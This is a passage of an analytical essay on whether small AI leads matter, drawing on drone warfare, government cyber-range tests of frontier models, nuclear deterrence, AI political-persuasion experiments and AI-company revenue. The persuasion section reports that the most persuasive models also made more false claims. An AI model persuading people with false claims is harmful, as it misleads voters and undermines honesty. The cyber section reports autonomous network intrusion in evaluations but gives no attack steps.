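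Ukraine's drones did not require the best AI. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that the drones run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. A country whose labs were six months behind the frontier could build the same systems. Ukraine shows what an advantage in AI can do, but it is poor evidence about the effects of a lead in frontier models. It fits Ding's emphasis on adoption rather well.

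### How quickly the other side responded

Both armies have repeatedly found ways to weaken an advantage, and then ways to restore it:

| Advantage | What weakened it | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones steered by radio | Russian jamming, which had cut hit rates by mid-2024 | Added AI guidance, on a large scale from 2025 |
| Satellite navigation for Ukraine's longer-range drones | Jamming and false signals | Compared camera images with stored satellite pictures of the terrain |
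| Software that recognises targets | New decoys, camouflage and other evasion | Updated the software with fresh combat data |
| Russian use of Starlink satellite internet | SpaceX, which runs Starlink, blocked it in February 2026 | Looked for other ways to keep in contact with drones |

The second row comes from Ukraine's defence ministry, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

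The dates are too rough to give an exact lifetime for any advantage, but Ukraine seems to have needed about a year to counter jamming on a large scale. The advantage from AI guidance may last longer than the one from radio control did, because Russia can't jam a signal that the drone no longer needs. The advantage from target recognition looks less durable. CSIS reports that the range of target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, but that the software needs constant updates as the enemy changes its methods. An army that stopped updating it would gradually lose the benefit even if its rival's AI never improved.

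The Starlink block was one company's decision about a communications link and had nothing to do with AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines far behind the front, although it was unlikely to end the campaign. An observer might otherwise have attributed this effect to better or worse targeting software.

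Training and numbers also matter. Army Technology attributes part of the success of Ukrainian drones to Russian soldiers who freeze when a drone attacks because nobody has taught them what to do. Under Lanchester's square law, a force that hits three times as often is only as strong as one with 1.7 times as many units. In a war fought with millions of drones, a rival could make up that difference by building more of them.

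AI guidance lowered the cost of a hit in Ukraine and made some strikes possible that would otherwise have failed. It had not ended the war by June 2026, more than a year after AI targeting began to spread, but it may still have been important. Ukraine might have lost ground without it, and a front line can stay still because both sides have large advantages that cancel each other out.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

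Cyber operations are a better test of frontier models because an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Later models did better, and on 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy:

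| Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

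The later results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together. If two equally good models succeeded nine times between them in ten runs each, they would differ by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time, so the gap between 6 and 3 could easily be luck. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and the two newer OpenAI models always did, which is much too large a gap to be luck. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and that nobody deliberately planted a way in.

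This is the best evidence so far that a fairly small lead can produce an all-or-nothing difference in what a model can do. The result surprised AISI, whose chief executive had expected the range to last much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The newer of the two models that succeeded was mainly faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

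However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats about Zero Energy. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Some standard Windows defences were off, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The Last Ones was easier still, since it had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

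Some of the limits may have lowered the models' results, which AISI thinks could improve with larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

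Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The attackers often used cheap open models, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker didn't already have. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. That may be enough to change the outcome for an organisation with poor security, since an attacker who checks for every known weakness will find any that the organisation has left unfixed.

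In November 2026 an attack disrupted some online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government had not identified the tools and that Burnham's statement was not a completed forensic finding. The attack did not interrupt payments, the department's most important job.

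### Whether a head start helps defenders

Developers with a lead can try to use it to benefit the public by giving defenders a new model first. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the attacker could use an average of 25 when each side found half. If a better model lets the defender find 90 per cent while the attacker still finds half, the average falls to 5. If the attacker gets the better model instead, it rises to 45.

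But the defender also has to repair the flaws it finds. If it finds 90 per cent of the flaws but repairs only half of those in time, the attacker can use an average of 27.5 flaws, slightly more than when neither side had the better model and the defender fixed everything it found. The NCSC now tells organisations to install repairs within hours rather than days.

The head start can also be short. Mythos Preview appeared in early April 2026, and by the end of the month GPT-5.5 had nearly matched it on The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the lead promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Open-weight models follow within months, and no company controls who uses them.

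A few weeks of early access can still help a defender who is ready to use it. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for security flaws. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Early access therefore offsets an attacker's advantage for organisations that can act on what they find, but it does much less for a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff. It also does little against a hostile government with an equally good model.

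### What nuclear retaliation rules out

In the debate about small leads in AI, the largest possible gain is victory over a rival great power. But a rival with a secure nuclear second strike can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Countries protect their missiles for this purpose by hiding them in submarines, moving them on trucks or keeping them in hardened silos. An attacker with better AI might therefore win every conventional battle and still lose more than it could gain.

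To escape retaliation, the attacker has to destroy practically every launcher. If it has a probability d of destroying each of n launchers, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is dⁿ. For a country with 100 launchers:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
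| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even the 90 per cent chance of success in the last row may not be enough to tempt anyone to attack. If a successful attack has value G and a failed one does harm L, attacking is worthwhile only if 0.9G is greater than 0.1L. Losing cities must therefore be less than nine times as bad as victory is good. The defender can also build more launchers. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, another 100 launchers cut its chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 per cent.

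In the table, however, an improvement from 90 to 95 per cent achieves almost nothing, while one from 95 to 99 per cent makes a disarming strike imaginable. If AI brought an attacker close to that threshold, a small further advance could matter a great deal.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors had already made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. AI could make them even easier to find by searching satellite images for mobile launchers or picking out a submarine's faint signals from ocean noise. It could also help defenders design decoys and plan less predictable patrols. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation wrote in 2018 that a rival's beliefs about AI may matter as much as what AI can do. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are visible may put its missiles on higher alert, which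 would make accidental war more likely.

The calculation also assumes that each launcher survives or fails independently. A cyberattack that blocked every launch order at once would defeat 100 launchers as easily as one. Nuclear states prepare for a loss of communication; British submarine commanders, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for that situation. No cyber range has tested a model against anything of this kind, and the Zero Energy results are very weak evidence about it.

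The threat of nuclear retaliation is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a few months' lead in AI would let one great power conquer another. It protects much less against smaller losses, because a threat to destroy cities over a stolen database or a lost village is hard to believe. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop Ukraine from fighting back with drones, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to deter Russia. Nuclear weapons also cannot protect a government from its own officers if those officers have the better AI.

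## Evidence from elections and political persuasion

Even with better AI, an officer needs soldiers or weapons to seize a government. A politician can win the same power lawfully by changing a small number of votes, because the candidate with the most votes wins the whole office. How much an AI advantage matters in an election depends on how many votes AI can change and whether a rival's AI changes them back.

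### How few voters can decide an election

Suppose a million people vote, and the winner gets 505,000 votes to her rival's 495,000, a margin of one percentage point. Every voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so 5,001 switches reverse the result. If a campaign reaches a share f of all voters and switches a share s of the people it reaches, it overcomes a margin m when

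f × s > m/2

A campaign that reaches 20 per cent of voters therefore has to switch just over 2.5 per cent of those it reaches, since 2.5 per cent of 20 per cent is half of one per cent of all voters.

That makes the task sound slightly easier than it is. If the 200,000 people are typical voters, 99,000 of them already support the losing candidate, so her campaign has to win over about 5 per cent of the other 101,000. If it instead persuaded people who would have stayed at home to vote for her, it would need twice as many successes, because each one adds a vote without removing one from the other side.

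Real elections can be this close. Karol Nawrocki won the second round of Poland's 2025 presidential election by 1.8 percentage points. In the 2020 US presidential election, the Electoral College would have tied if about 21,500 Biden voters, in the right proportions across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, had voted for Donald Trump instead.

| Election | Margin in votes | Switches needed | Share to switch if a campaign reaches 20% of voters |
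|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 10,000 of 1 million | 5,001 | 2.5% |
| Poland, 2025 | 370,000 of 20.8 million | 185,000 | 4.4% |
| Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, 2020 | 43,000 of 11.7 million | 21,500 | 0.9% |

### Experiments with paid participants

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

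The models persuaded best when they filled their messages with facts and evidence, although the most persuasive ones also tended to make more false claims. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and over a third of its effect remained a month later. However, *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which deep conversations with AI worked no better than a single basic argument.

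Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could change opinions about candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that argued for one of the top two candidates. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part.

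In the American experiment, the AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the previous two elections. The AI arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points towards him. Particle News' *Peer Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads* reports larger effects in Canada and Poland, of around ten percentage points among opposition voters.

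In 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three of the experiments were about British policy issues, with these results:

| Persuader | Change in opinion | AI's advantage |
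|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could deliver. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54, and its advantage vanished when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a debater.

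The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

A voter who moves from 20 to 24 on a 100-point scale still votes the same way. Suppose everyone below 50 supports the leading candidate, with 5 per cent of her supporters spread evenly between 40 and 50 and the rest below 40. If an AI moves them all up by 3.9 points, 39 per cent of the group between 40 and 50 will pass 50, which is about 2 per cent of her supporters. In the million-vote example, the losing campaign reaches 101,000 of her supporters and switches about 2,000, fewer than the 5,001 it needs to win. Switching that many could have reversed a margin of up to 0.4 points.

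The ten-point effect, which according to Particle News included vote intentions, would have been large enough to reverse Poland's result if Trzaskowski's campaign had reached a fifth of all voters and the effect had held on polling day. The campaign would have had to switch about 8.7 per cent of the Nawrocki supporters it reached, but reaching that many voters would have taken more than four million conversations.

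The conversations would also have had to happen shortly before the vote. According to one summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, or about three points out of ten. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect, and so was AI's effect on a new donation decision. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated.

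Field experiments, which measure how real voters respond to real campaigns, give much more reason for doubt. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier experiments and found an average effect on candidate choice of zero. They then ran nine of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average of zero.

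PoliSciData summarises two exceptions. Contact long before election day can persuade people, but the effect tends to fade. Contact can also work when a candidate takes unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invests heavily in finding voters it can persuade. Working America, a group allied to trade unions, ran early experiments to find such voters. In one state this gained it an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017). At that rate, 200,000 conversations would gain 11,200 votes, enough to overcome a margin of 10,000.

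These field experiments predate today's chatbots, so they can't rule out that a well-informed AI does better than a canvasser with a script. They do show that surveys can be very misleading. Participants in the AI experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a voter at home can ignore a message. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real politics.

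Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million people on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 1 per cent. Taylor won easily, so the result does not show whether the assistant changed any votes.

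A company that sells such a service gave higher figures in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying* (2026). It estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, only 0.5 to 2 per cent of the people a campaign texts would have anything like the long conversations in the experiments.

If the losing campaign in the example texted all million voters and 1 per cent of them talked to its AI, it would have 10,000 conversations. If 5 per cent of those people switched sides, the campaign would gain 500 votes and cut the margin by 1,000, or a tenth of a point. That could decide a race as close as Florida's in the 2000 presidential election, where the margin was 537 votes out of about 6 million, but it could decide very few others.

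### When both campaigns have good models

All these calculations assume that only one campaign uses AI, but its rival can usually buy a similar model. The gap between the two models then matters more than the effect of either one alone.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured that gap in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they tested models from four companies on 12,988 people. The arguments were for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and against a $15 minimum wage. The table shows how many percentage points each persuader added to the share of people who took its side.

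| Persuader | Tuition fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

(The human figure for the minimum wage is an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment.) The best model beat the second best by 1.5 points on one issue and 1.8 on the other. Each estimate has a standard error of over one point, so gaps of that size could be luck. Claude models came first again when the researchers tested newer models that November, so some real difference seems likely. But each of these models beat the human videos by far more than the best model beat the second best.

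If each campaign has c conversations with the other's supporters and switches shares s₁ and s₂ of them, the margin moves by

2c(s₁ − s₂)

If each campaign holds 10,000 conversations and the gap is 1.5 percentage points, the campaign with the better model gains 300 votes on its rival, or 0.03% of the million-vote total. With 100,000 conversations each, it gains 0.3%. Both are high estimates, because the calculation counts every change of mind about tuition fees as a changed vote.

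Reaching more people can make up for a worse model. A campaign that persuades 6.5 per cent of people to switch in 10,000 conversations gains 650 voters, while a rival that persuades 5 per cent in 20,000 conversations gains 1,000. For the candidates for mayor, the number of voters willing to talk to their AI would probably matter more than which company they bought it from. Some experts told KERA News that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, and that lead could matter more than having the best model. Reluctance to use AI may not last. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), but his campaign used chatbots to text voters.

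How a campaign sets up its model can also matter more than which model it chooses. Chen and colleagues found that an instruction to argue with facts made GPT-4.1 about 4 points less persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, though it slightly helped the other models. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o of the same size with different final training. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

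They warned that powerful groups with private access to better training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. But their own training methods raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign without access to the best commercial models might therefore catch up cheaply.

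If both sides have the best model, the company that supplies it may gain power instead. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A supplier can also reach voters directly when they ask a chatbot for advice, with no opposing campaign in the conversation.

In October 2026, 8 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used chatbots for election information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper based in London. The newspaper also describes a Yale study in which about 2,500 regular chatbot users asked about their Senate races. Once users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The study did not measure whether the recommendations favoured a party.

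If 8 per cent of the voters in the million-vote example consulted a chatbot, its supplier would have to change the votes of just over 6 per cent of them to reverse a one-point margin. That is possible in principle, but there is no good evidence that any company has tried it. Shortly after the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers put election questions to ChatGPT through the accounts of 167 users in five states. *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better candidate in only 5.5 per cent of answers to people who stated a priority, and in 2 of 576 before the election. Most of the candidates it named were Democrats. Personalised answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, which would tend to confirm votes more than change them.

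NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that in tests before the midterms, 5.9 per cent of chatbots' answers about how to vote could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Such errors can keep people from voting, but they favour a candidate only if one side's supporters are more likely to rely on the chatbots that make them.

### The normal-technology prediction and the 2026 elections

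Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The donation experiment is the closest test so far, because participants gave away money they could have kept. The AI easily beat professional fundraisers, but someone who gives a few pence to a children's charity may not feel that this goes against their interests. It is much harder to talk people out of their savings, or into voting for a candidate who would harm them.

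Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also assumed that the humans would have teamwork and simple tools. The debaters wrote alone and could not send prepared answers, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. Since the slowed-down AI only tied with the coached debaters, a team with a good library of facts might close much of the gap with the full-speed AI. Even so, the results should lower confidence in the prediction. Their argument that speed helps computers little in forecasting does not seem to apply to persuasion, since speed apparently accounted for most of the AI's advantage in these conversations.

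*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stated in 2025 that many widely predicted risks, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had "not materialized". By November 2026, campaigns and foreign governments were using AI to try to influence voters. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million before the midterms. Republicans sponsored most of the nearly 300 advertisements. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

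Talarico won, and the Democrats won nationally by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Foreign campaigns, some run with AI, seemed to struggle to find an audience, and there was no sign that anyone had altered vote counts. Nothing about the result suggests that AI decided it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's statement still holds if it refers to outcomes.

A small advantage is hard to detect in a landslide, though. If the advertisements had moved every race half a point towards the Republicans, the Democrats would still have won comfortably, and the polls would have looked about right. Most of the advertisements were also videos, while the strongest experimental results come from long conversations. The Wisconsin election did involve conversations, but it was just as one-sided.

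A campaign could measure the effect of AI conversations on votes in a close race. Because ballots are secret, it would have to offer the conversations to voters in a randomly chosen half of precincts and compare the official counts with those from the other half.

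## Evidence from competition for market share

A market can grow while companies compete for it, whereas an election has a fixed number of offices to fill. Market shares add up to 100 per cent, so one company's share can rise only if another's falls, but sales, profits and customers' savings can all rise together.

### A price war with a tiny edge

Suppose two firms make identical products at a cost of 20 per unit, and buyers purchase a million units a year from whichever firm charges less. Competition has pushed the price down to 20, so the firms split the sales and neither makes a profit. AI then cuts the first firm's unit cost to 9.90 and the second firm's to 10. The first firm can then take every sale by charging just under 10, a price its rival can't match without losing money.

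This contest for market share could hardly be more decisive, since a cost advantage of 1 per cent is enough to win the whole market. But the winner earns only about 0.10 a unit, or 100,000 a year, while buyers save about 10 a unit, or 10 million. If c₁ and c₂ are the two firms' unit costs and Q is the number of units sold, then:

winner's profit ≈ (c₂ − c₁) × Q

If the AI system cost 200,000 a year, the winner would lose money despite selling to everyone. The loser's owners are no poorer than before, because they weren't making a profit, but their employees may lose their jobs.

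How the gains are divided depends mostly on the rival. The table is based on the assumption that customers would still buy a million units at a price of 20.

| Situation | First firm's share | Its profit per unit | Buyers' saving per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts both firms' costs to 10 | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| AI cuts costs to 9.90 and 10 | 100% | About 0.10 | About 10 |
| The rival has no AI, so its cost stays at 20 | 100% | About 10.10 | Almost nothing |
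| The rival has closed and the price returns to 20 | 100% | 10.10 | 0 |

A market share of 100 per cent can therefore be worth 0.10 a unit or a hundred times as much.

Few real products are identical. In a standard model that goes back to the economist Harold Hotelling, buyers differ in which product they prefer and how strongly. If t is the most that any buyer would pay extra for their favourite, the first firm's share is

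share = 1/2 + (c₂ − c₁) / 6t

With t = 1, the same advantage of 0.10 gives the first firm 51.7 per cent of the market instead of all of it. Both firms can charge almost 11 and earn about 1 per unit.

Switching costs, which Pilz and colleagues count among a leader's defences, can also protect a firm that has fallen behind. A customer who would have to spend 0.50 a unit on retraining staff won't switch to save 0.10. The weaker firm also benefits if the leader's capacity is limited. If the leader can make only 600,000 units, the remaining buyers must go elsewhere. Network effects favour the leader, since a product that becomes more useful with each new user can turn a small early lead in sales into a large one. The greatest risk to buyers is that a rival leaves the market. Once the rival has sold its factory, the leader can raise the price and keep the savings from AI for itself, at least until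 another firm enters.

### Whether revenue follows the best model

AI developers compete partly on the quality of their models, and the top model changes often. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

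The count appears to cover models rather than companies, so it rises even when a developer replaces its own leading model. Some changes in the lead may also be measurement error. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which ProPakistani described as Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. But a table from Epoch AI shows GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead, at 161.3 to 161.0, with a margin of error of several points for each.

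Revenue moved differently. The OpenAI figures below come from The Information, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the same third-quarter figure to an anonymous source. Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Quarterly figures in such filings are usually unaudited.

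| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI (anonymous sources) | Anthropic (filing, probably unaudited) | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 55% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 37% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 37% |

The shares are approximate, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Even so, OpenAI clearly suffered a relative loss to Anthropic while making an absolute gain, as its quarterly revenue grew by 75 per cent.

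Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter, although OpenAI's models led Epoch AI's index until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, had become useful enough to cause a surge in revenue around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Opus 4.5 scored almost four points less on the index than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. Customers seem to have paid for a tool that did one valuable job well, a strength that an average of many benchmarks may not show.

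OpenAI's sales in the autumn also support the idea that good models bring in money. They surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after a cooler reception for GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. But GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the Zero Energy cyber range faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra, so improving on the previous model in one field did not guarantee more sales.

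Anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. OpenAI's finance chief had publicly confirmed a figure close to $50 billion for September, but Reuters could not verify the November figure, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that Anthropic's latest stated run rate was $81 billion.

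Run rates need careful reading. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. *From Bad To Worse* (2026), an unsigned market commentary from Freedom Bunker, says the company later blamed the gap on partners' gross revenue.

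Price also makes it hard to isolate the effect of model quality. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, another Journal article, uses data from OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers' models. Anthropic's share of what 120,000 companies spent on Anthropic and OpenAI fell from three quarters in January to about half in September. Between those months, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and cut the price of one version by 80 per cent. Customers on this platform evidently switch developers within weeks, since Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's share then reached nearly 60 per cent after GPT-6 before falling back to the mid-30s.

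Other platforms give different results. On the gateway run by the software company Vercel, Anthropic received at least 61 per cent of spending every month from December 2025 to August 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Open-weight models handled 56 per cent of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, but received only 14 per cent of the money. Those figures imply that a token from a closed model cost about eight times as much, on average, as one from an open-weight model. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, told an interviewer that tokens matter more than revenue. By that measure, open-weight models were ahead of both Anthropic and OpenAI on Vercel's gateway.

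As in the price-war example, customers have gained a lot from this competition. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23 per cent in August. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic lost $567 million despite leading in revenue. A large share of a fast-growing market therefore need not bring a profit. The losses don't prove that either company sells tokens below cost, since both also spend heavily on computing power and research.

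### More code, but little more use

Companies that use AI may have the same problem. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone, and these are the estimated combined effects of using all of them:

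| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to people who still have to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. One stage of production shows what this implies. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort spent on it and Y the finished output. If X and H have equal weight, then

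Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. A company could then gain more on its rivals by hiring another reviewer than by buying a better coding model.

These are observational estimates, and people who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. A randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite found that coding agents reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19 per cent in 2025. The new study covers later tools and many more people, but it can't measure software quality directly.

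Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost no users.

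One possible reason is that people have a fixed amount of attention for new apps. If 1,000 new apps share a million downloads and AI raises the number of apps to 1,500, the average falls from 1,000 downloads to 667. Developers would be working faster but only taking users from one another.

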